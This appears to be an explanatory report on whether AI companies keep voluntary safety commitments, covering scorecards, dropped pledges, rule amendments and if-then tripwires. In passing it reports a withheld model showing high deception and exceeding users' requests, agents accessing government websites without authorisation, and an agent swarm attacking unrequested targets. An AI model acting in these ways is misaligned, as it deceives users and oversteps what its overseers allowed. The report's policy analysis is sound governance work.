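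Ratings depended heavily on how much detail a company gave. On the accord's website, Google wrote in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the Brennan Center rated its commitment to public education as partly met. When Google listed information panels about elections and a €25 million investment in media literacy in its letter to Warner, the Brennan Center raised the rating to fully met. The final scorecard used each company's best rating from the three rounds, so one answer with little detail did not lower a company's score, but companies that answered more often had an advantage.

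Other answers contained little that the graders could assess. X, the social media platform, assured Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but did not explain what the teams did. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative without describing what it had contributed.

The Brennan Center handled inapplicable promises more sensibly than Wang and colleagues did. Arm designs processors and runs no social media platform, so the Brennan Center marked the promises about moderating content as not applicable instead of giving Arm credit for them.

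### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas against absolute standards of safety, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June. Only some of the indicators concern promises. DeepSeek, for example, received an F although it had never signed the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Signed the Seoul commitments | Had published a safety framework |
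|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

All nine companies received better grades for sharing information than for preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic, for example, received a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for preparation. Companies that publish a lot about safety may therefore still lack a convincing plan for the most serious risks.

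The Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It based this on a gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI between what leaders said in public and how their companies did business and responded to legislation. Its reviewers mainly cited lobbying. They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's Senate Bill 53 and for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and called Google "largely uncooperative on policy". Such conduct casts doubt on a company's statements in favour of regulation, but it does not show whether the company ran the safety tests it had promised.

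The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the same. A score based on a company's current promises could miss this, because the company no longer has to meet a promise it has deleted.

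The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not neutral. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 superintelligence statement, which the institute organised. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai did. The reviewers could weight the indicators within each area as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much these two indicators affected the results.

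The index also shares the other studies' main weakness, which is that it relies on what companies disclose. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and it acknowledged that it often could not tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It did not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places in this index and in the study of the White House commitments, but both rankings reward companies that publish more.

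### What happened to expired climate targets

Corporate climate targets are a useful comparison because a company can either meet or miss a target to cut emissions by a stated percentage by a stated year. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu examined 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9 per cent) had missed their targets. Another 320 (31 per cent) had targets that "disappeared", meaning the companies stopped reporting on them without disclosing the outcome.

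The remaining 633 companies, about 61 per cent, met their targets. If every company with an unknown outcome had failed, the failure rate would be 39 per cent instead of 9. Counting only the known outcomes would give a success rate of 88 per cent.

This problem is larger in studies of AI companies. For the White House commitments, 47 per cent of scores were zeros, and nobody can tell how many of these represent broken promises. The emissions study could at least separate companies that admitted missing a target from those that stopped reporting.

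Companies faced few consequences for missing their climate targets. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and the researchers found no significant stock market reaction and no significant change in the companies' environmental ratings. Yet companies' press coverage and ratings had improved after they announced the targets. If AI companies face the same incentives, they can gain from making a promise and lose little by quietly abandoning it. But large AI companies attract far more attention than most of the 1,041 firms, so they may find it harder to drop a promise unnoticed.

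Meeting a target does not prove that the target caused the cut. The pandemic reduced business activity in 2020, which would have helped some companies reach their targets whatever they had done to prepare.

### Whether the promises changed anything

As with pledges by individuals, a high score may partly reflect things that companies would have done anyway. Suppose an invented company, Tarn AI, promises ten safety measures when it already has eight in place, and then adds none. It would score 80 per cent. A rival that made the same promise with one measure in place, and then added four, would score only 50 per cent, although the promise may have changed its behaviour much more.

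Some of the scores probably include credit for things companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 White House signatories earned the point for describing what their models could do, which companies have to do to sell them. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, Adobe's list of steps taken as part of its commitment begins with its role as a co-founder of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which it launched in 2019, more than four years before it signed the accord.

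There are too few frontier developers for a good comparison between signatories and similar companies that did not sign. In the Future of Life Institute's index, five of the seven Seoul signatories had published a safety framework and neither of the two non-signatories had. Differences between the United States and China, rather than signing, could explain much of this pattern. All five American companies signed and published a framework. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai signed, and none published one. The institute also suggested that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects different things of them.

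The timing of the frameworks is better evidence that a promise had some effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Anthropic had published its framework before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot explain that one. California did not pass its law requiring frameworks until September 2025. The companies may also have been preparing for European rules that took effect that August, but those rules do not explain why so many frameworks appeared in the same month. The most likely explanation is that a specific task with a public deadline made some companies act, or at least act sooner.

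Publishing a framework was also one of the easiest things the Seoul signatories promised to do. They made a harder promise to abandon any model whose risks they could not bring below their own thresholds. Graders can test that promise only if a company has such a model and outsiders find out about it.

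## What happens when keeping a commitment becomes costly

Most safety promises are easy to keep until the company really wants to do what they forbid. Companies have faced this with six well-known commitments, and they abandoned four of them in whole or in part.

| Commitment | Price of keeping it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20 per cent of its computing power for alignment research | Chips that its products also needed | Reportedly never supplied the full share, and disbanded the team in May 2024 |
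| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Military contracts | Dropped the pledge in February 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023: fixed safety requirements before release | Customers lost to less careful rivals | Allowed itself in April 2025 to relax them if a rival released a risky system |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training if safeguards fell behind | Its place in the race | Dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026 |
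| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Its Pentagon business | Kept both limits in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: no release of a model that fails its safety requirements | A launch planned for October | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |

The six cases are known because they made news, so they cannot show how often companies keep costly promises. They are more useful for understanding how such promises fail.

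### Commitments that gave way

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share.

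OpenAI did not withdraw the promise. When US senators asked about it that summer, the company replied that the 20 per cent had always been meant for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. The promise is much easier to keep on that reading, because the 20 per cent could include safety work OpenAI has to do anyway to sell its products.

The original wording was also unclear about the amount. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 a year later. A promise of 20 units spread evenly over four years would have given the team 5 units a year, less than 2 per cent of the later total. A promise of a fifth of whatever OpenAI owned would have given the team 60 units by then. Scarce chips and fast-growing demand for ChatGPT probably explain much of the shortfall. The team may also have lost influence after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November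 2023. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people who knew the team talked about it.

Google made its weapons pledge under pressure from its staff, thousands of whom had objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In June 2018 it listed applications of AI that it would not pursue, including technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to people. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, so the pledge may have cost it less than the contract's full value.

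On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles without the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In place of the ban, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The Future of Life Institute found that its rivals Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

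Google may have wanted to help democracies, to win contracts or both. Outsiders cannot tell which from the change itself, because either motive would lead the company to sign the same deals. Fourteen months after the change, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose.

OpenAI's change of April 2025 was different, because it anticipated a cost that the company had not yet faced. The first version of its safety framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was no higher than "medium". It published the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", then "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

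1. confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed;
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
3. assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and others criticised the clause. The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders would learn that OpenAI had used the clause. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one may add little to the overall risk. The condition is therefore easiest to meet when OpenAI would most want to relax its rules.

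The fourth condition sets a low floor. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 80 on some scale and the rival's rated 40, OpenAI could lower its own to 41. If every developer had the same clause, one careless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. In OpenAI's defence, a company that admits in advance that it may weaken its safeguards misleads people less than one that breaks a promise never to do so.

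### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it wrote that the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

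Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to the recommendations on its own.

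Company insiders publicly gave much the same reason. According to Semafor, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member favoured flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic also told Business Insider that AI lacked effective regulation, as Firstpost reported.

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a highly capable model it has built or is about to build. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions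 are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation that people worried about a race fear most. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough.

The timing makes Anthropic's explanation less convincing. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Yet since October 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones crossed a danger threshold. To use that exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. It could have kept its commitment to pause and used the exception if the need arose, but by rewriting the policy it avoided having to show that the need had arisen.

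Commercial pressure is another possible motive. Investors had put $30 billion into Anthropic that month, and a pause would have hurt the growth they were paying for. But a company that sincerely feared losing to careless rivals would also have wanted the change, so investors' interests do not show that the stated reason was false.

### Limits that held

Anthropic refused to drop another commitment in the same week. In July 2025 it had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, on terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract and to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

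On 26 February, two days after version 3.0 took effect, Dario Amodei wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the designation. Anthropic challenged it in court.

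The contract was small for a company with billions of dollars in annual sales, but the designation threatened its business with every firm that works for the military. Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed a ban on Anthropic's Mythos model more than six months later. The article mentions official scrutiny of what Mythos can do but does not connect the ban to the two limits, so the ban may not have resulted from Anthropic keeping them.

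Refusing also benefited Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and staff at rival companies publicly backed Anthropic. A company could foresee some of these benefits, and it may also refuse because it fears being blamed if its model kills the wrong people. Even so, few insincere companies would provoke their own government for such uncertain gains, and the refusal is among the strongest evidence any AI company has given that it meant what it said.

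The refusal is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model. Turning down two uses left it free to develop Claude as fast as before, whereas a pause would have affected its whole business. The limit on weapons may not be permanent, because Amodei tied it to the reliability of current models.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra followed two developments that had raised the company's concern, both named in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) described it as a swarm of AI agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The other was early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had paused parts of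 its work on the model, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described as possibly the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed work on a model over cyber concerns.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to businesses. The release was consistent with OpenAI's framework, which requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model but does not forbid releasing one.

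OpenAI did hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Ray described the October release as scrapped, while Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) described it as delayed. Beaumont also reported that, a week before the confirmation, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident of having additional safeguards.

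OpenAI gave up the launch of an improved model, but it could still sell its leading product, GPT-6 Astra. It also had commercial and legal reasons not to release a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions. Politics may have mattered too, because OpenAI's president was due at the White House the next day and the company had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Publicity is a less likely motive, because the Wall Street Journal broke the news before OpenAI confirmed it.

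Nobody outside OpenAI can tell where "the bar" was or how far the model fell short. Several academics made similar points in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

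### How companies change their own rules

An escape clause lets the maker of a commitment suspend or weaken it under certain conditions. OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival does. Anthropic's 2023 policy had one for emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. These clauses are easiest to check when the condition is a public event, such as a rival's release, and hardest when the condition is the company's own assessment of risk.

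A company with a general right to amend its commitments needs no other escape clause, because it can replace a rule without proving that an emergency exists. Google wrote in 2018 that its list of forbidden applications "may evolve", and Anthropic calls its policy a "living document".

Some changes are hard to spot. After OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out that its list of changes didn't mention that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* quoted his complaint. In January 2024, The Intercept noticed that OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy days earlier. OpenAI said it had wanted to make the policy clearer. In both cases, outsiders could show what had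 changed only because someone had the earlier text.

Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, with a change log. It also provides "redlines", which mark every altered word, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which ended the pause. Version 3.0 was so thorough a rewrite that a redline might have been hard to read, but without one, readers had to compare the two documents themselves to find what had been removed. Versions 3.0 to 3.3 all took effect within about three months, so an outside assessor could easily finish judging a version after it had been replaced.

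Companies give little warning when they change their safety frameworks. Anthropic promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", which allows it to give no notice. California's law requires large developers to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, so critics can respond only after the change takes effect.

Companies usually keep the power to approve changes to their own commitments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its directors. The Trust has more power over some decisions under the policy. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' systems already impose similar risks, both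 the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. But the board need only consult the Trust before removing that requirement.

According to OpenAI (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to its leaders, and a board committee can delay a release until the committee is satisfied about safety. That power offers less protection if the company's leaders can change the standard a model has to meet.

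### The dispute over Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers also cite the dropped pause commitment.

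Critics had made a similar case in February. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

Anthropic announced the February change in a post on the day it took effect and explained it at length in the policy itself, so it is unfair to say the company acted "quietly". Critics are right that the change weakened the promise. It is less clear that Anthropic broke the promise, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and no outsider has shown that it passed a point at which the old rules required a pause. But people who joined or invested in the company because of the promise had good reason to expect it to last until it was needed.

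This evidence does not fully support the signatories' conclusion, because a company that will not bind itself to pause may still be more careful than its rivals. The signatories also include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, so they probably disagree about what a safe company would do.

Anthropic's main reply is that pausing alone could hand the lead to less careful companies. Whether a pause raises the overall risk depends on how much safer it makes the careful developer and how much it helps a careless rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two are equally likely to build very powerful AI first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the careful developer is first and 20 per cent if the rival is. The overall risk is then 12.5 per cent. If the careful developer pauses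 alone, the risk if it is first falls to 3 per cent, but its chance of being first falls to 20 per cent, so the overall risk rises to 16.6 per cent.

The pause makes everyone safer if the rival had been cutting corners to keep up and the pause lets it take enough care to bring its risk below about 15 per cent. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals and its own speed does not make them much more reckless. Any developer can believe both things about itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei conceded part of the critics' point by writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

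Anthropic's later conduct also weakens the claim that it could not realistically act alone. In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

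The delay is modest evidence of sincerity. Outsiders cannot see Anthropic's training schedule, so they cannot confirm that training would otherwise have started in November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have welcomed the delay, or they may have been reacting to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company is also making a sacrifice that is harder to dismiss, moving more than 100 people from teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

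Anthropic chose the delay and can choose differently next time, so the delay does not restore the old commitment. The 2023 policy would have required a pause when safeguards fell behind a published standard. Amodei's new assurance, that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

Developers also reply that they wrote the early rules before they knew enough. This is convincing for some of the details. For example, Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company extended this to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It could hardly have known that before trying. The same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which created more work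 for Anthropic.

Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its emergency clause shows that it had considered reckless ones, so ignorance is a poor excuse for dropping its promise to pause. Amodei has since argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling advanced AI from the models of the time, but that slowing down is valuable now. This supports keeping the promise, which would have applied only to more capable models. Anthropic dropped it in February, and by September was calling for the industry to slow down.

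### Telling learning from retreat

A company may loosen a rule because it has discovered that the rule was wrong, or because the rule has begun to hurt. Suppose the invented company Tarn AI, which promised not to release models scoring above 20 per cent on a test of biological-weapons knowledge, added this rule about revisions:

"Tarn will publish any proposed change 90 days before it takes effect, with the old and new wording side by side. It will state what evidence prompted the change and how close its models are to the current limit. A weaker limit will not apply to any model that Tarn has already begun to train. The Ashby Institute must approve any change that weakens a limit, and any change to this rule."

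The notice period would let critics examine Tarn's reasons while Tarn could still reconsider. Publishing both wordings would prevent the kind of omission that Adler found at OpenAI. Tarn would also have to name its evidence, so outsiders could check whether it was new and whether it supported the change. "Our competitors are moving faster", even if true, would not show that models scoring above 20 per cent were less dangerous than Tarn had thought.

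A company has the most reason to weaken a rule just before the rule applies, so it matters that the company states how close its models were to the limit. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its next level of security did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated that level for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic may have learned while preparing for the standard that the original requirement was unrealistic, but a company that simply could not meet the requirement would have acted the same way.

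A company nearing a limit may revise its commitment without weakening it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework when Astra approached the Critical level, and that it introduced monitoring that added about 20 per cent to its computing costs. A company that only wanted an easier rule would have had little reason to take on that expense. If Tarn could not apply a weaker limit to models already in training, it would gain much less from changing the limit at a convenient time, and outsiders would have less reason to suspect it of doing so.

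A series of revisions is more informative than any single one. Suppose a company that revises its rules in good faith as it learns loosens them in half of its revisions and tightens them in the other half, while a company retreating from its commitments loosens them nine times in ten. The retreating company would be about 19 times as likely as the learning one to loosen its rules five times in a row. The learning company would be about four times as likely as the retreating one to loosen them three times and tighten them twice. The true proportions are unknown, and a company whose first rules were much too strict would loosen most of them in good faith. Changes also differ in importance, so dropping a promise to pause should count for far more than adding a reporting duty.

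Anthropic has adopted a weak rule of this kind for its published safety goals, which it distinguishes from hard commitments. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. The rule is based on the right distinction, but only Anthropic can say whether it tried hard enough. Tarn would need the institute's approval to weaken its limit. It would also need approval to change the revision rule, since otherwise it could delete the rule and then weaken the limit.

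A rule this strict might discourage companies from promising much. Tarn would know it could not easily correct an honest mistake, so it might choose a limit of 60 per cent to be safe. An expiry date would reduce the problem. If the promise lasted two years, Tarn could set a demanding limit without committing itself forever, and afterwards it would have to renew the promise or publicly decline to.

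## Wording a commitment so that it can be checked

Some disputes over AI pledges are more about words than facts, such as those over what counts as "support" in the 2018 weapons pledge and which work OpenAI's promised 20 per cent of computing power was for. Different wording could have prevented both disputes.

### Nine features of a checkable commitment

After scoring the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, targeted and open to public verification. A precise commitment specifies its goal and the evidence that would be enough to show that a company had met it. A targeted one applies only to companies whose business it fits. In practice, a drafter needs to include nine things:

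| Feature | What went wrong without it | Wording that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A named party | Elon Musk signed the September 2026 accord for xAI, but the December deadlines name SpaceX, its parent. Readers have to work out whose board must form the safety committee. | "SpaceX and every company it owns" |
| An observable act | Companies promised the White House that they would empower their trust and safety teams. Nobody could tell what would count. | "The team can delay any release, and we will publish every delay it orders." |
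| A threshold or quantity | OpenAI's 20 per cent could mean a fixed amount of computing power or a growing one. | "A fifth of all the computing power we use each quarter" |
| A date | The 2023 promise on watermarks had no deadline, so no company could miss it. | "By 31 March 2024" |
| Published evidence | Seven of the eight White House commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so researchers could not tell inaction from secrecy. | "A report every six months on each commitment" |
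| A named checker | Nobody has the authority to decide what "support" means in the weapons pledge. | "These three people will rule on disputes." |
| A rule on silence | When 320 companies stopped reporting on their climate targets, outsiders could not say whether they had failed. | "If we publish nothing by 31 January, we have broken this promise." |
| A rule for amendments | Google replaced its weapons pledge with new principles, and critics could respond only afterwards. | "We will publish any change 90 days before it takes effect." |
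| A stated consequence | A company that ignores the September 2026 accord faces no penalty. | "We will withdraw the model within seven days." |

Making a promise precise often means replacing an adjective with a number. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) considers an AI model that would give a malicious person a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests in a note that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent. The person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. An experiment could in principle show whether more than one attempt in ten would succeed, while experts could argue indefinitely about whether a chance is "substantial".

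The White House commitments were poorly targeted because every company signed the same list. A promise to protect model weights means little from a company that mostly uses other companies' models. Wang and colleagues suggested writing commitments either for individual companies or for one layer of the supply chain, with a list of the companies in that layer. Targeting commitments this way would also have stopped companies from earning full marks for watermarking when they made no audio or image models.

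To make commitments verifiable, the researchers proposed that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each promise. Such a report could also help show whether the company had changed its behaviour or was describing things it would have done anyway. They noted that the White House had already adopted some of their recommendations in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse.

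A rule on silence matters because a company that has broken a promise will usually do better by saying nothing than by admitting it. Counting silence as a breach removes that advantage, but it could be unfair to a company with a good reason for secrecy. For example, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that companies may have no authority to publish information they have shared with a government. A fairer rule would let a company give sensitive evidence to the checker in private, as long as the checker publishes a verdict by the deadline.

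The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights are a precedent for making reports compulsory in a voluntary scheme. They concern how companies, mainly in oil, gas and mining, protect their sites without abusing people's rights. According to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Accountability Formerly Verification Framework* (2026), companies that join must submit a written report every year, and the scheme's secretariat must also publish an annual report. A member that submits nothing has therefore visibly failed to meet a condition of membership.

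### If-then commitments

A promise about a model that does not exist yet often needs a condition as well as a date. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and is married to Anthropic's president, gives the general form. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay releasing or developing the model if it needs more time to prepare them. People can accept this whether they expect X next year or never. If X never arrives, the developer will have done little more than run the tests.

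Karnofsky calls the dangerous capability a "tripwire". His main example is the ability to coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to get such help. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

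The developer then needs a test that detects the tripwire. Karnofsky describes several, from the most informative to the most practical:

1. Novices try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. This would answer the question directly, but nobody could responsibly do it.
2. Novices attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between people. This is possible but slow and expensive.
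3. A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices by text message. Testers learn where the novices most need help, and can turn the conversations into quick questions for real models.
4. The model answers questions about biology and chemistry. Most tests in 2024 were of this simple kind.

Answering quiz questions is easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that does badly on a quiz probably cannot do the coaching. A good score does not show that it can, and may only mean that the model had memorised similar questions. A poor score can also mislead if the testers used clumsy prompts or did not give the model the right tools.

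Developers have since reached the point where easy tests are no longer useful. When Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July, without definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice meaningful help.

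Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research have been even harder to test. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of its automated tests of this ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of its own staff, in which no respondent thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. Outsiders cannot repeat such a survey as easily as an automated test, and the employees have a stake in the answer.

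The wording of the condition determines what happens when the tests are inconclusive. A developer that promises safeguards "if the model can coach a novice" can carry on without them until someone proves that it can. If the promise is instead to have safeguards "unless we can show that the model cannot coach a novice", the developer has to act as soon as its tests can no longer rule that out. This stricter wording will sometimes lead to expensive precautions for a harmless model, but under the looser wording a developer would benefit from having poor tests.

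### How much warning a developer needs

A promise that takes effect only when a model reaches the tripwire may take effect too late, so Karnofsky recommends a buffer. The developer acts when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. How large the buffer should be depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them and how long the safeguards take to build:

trigger = tripwire − monthly improvement × (months between tests + months to build safeguards)

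Suppose the invented company Tarn AI considers a score of 60 on some test dangerous. Its models gain 3 points a month, it tests them every six months, and its safeguards take four months to build. A model could pass the score that triggers work on safeguards the day after a test, gain 18 points before the next test, and gain another 12 while Tarn built the safeguards. Tarn should therefore set the trigger at 30. If it stopped training as soon as a test showed that a model had passed the trigger, it would need to allow only for the 18 points and could set the trigger at 42.

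If progress doubled to 6 points a month and Tarn kept training, the trigger would fall to zero. Tarn could keep it at 30 by testing every month instead. A commitment that fixes the trigger but not the frequency of testing can become unsafe even if its wording stays the same. Tarn should also lower the trigger if outsiders might get higher scores from its models than its own testers do.

OpenAI used a buffer of this kind when it paused parts of its work on Astra before concluding that the model had reached the Critical level. But it decided for itself how much evidence was enough, so outsiders could not have said in advance when it had to pause.

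The promised response needs a test too. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but let the company decide case by case which safeguards to use for which capability, so nobody could have accused it of using the wrong one. Karnofsky suggests a "red team", perhaps from outside the company, that tries to get dangerous help from the protected model and approves the safeguards only if those attempts fail. For this to be checkable, the commitment would also have to state how long the team has and what tools it can use, because almost any safeguard will withstand a brief, half-hearted attack.

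Karnofsky considers if-then commitments a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single capability marks the point at which a developer should act. Such commitments also cover only the dangers their drafters foresaw.

### An individual's pledge

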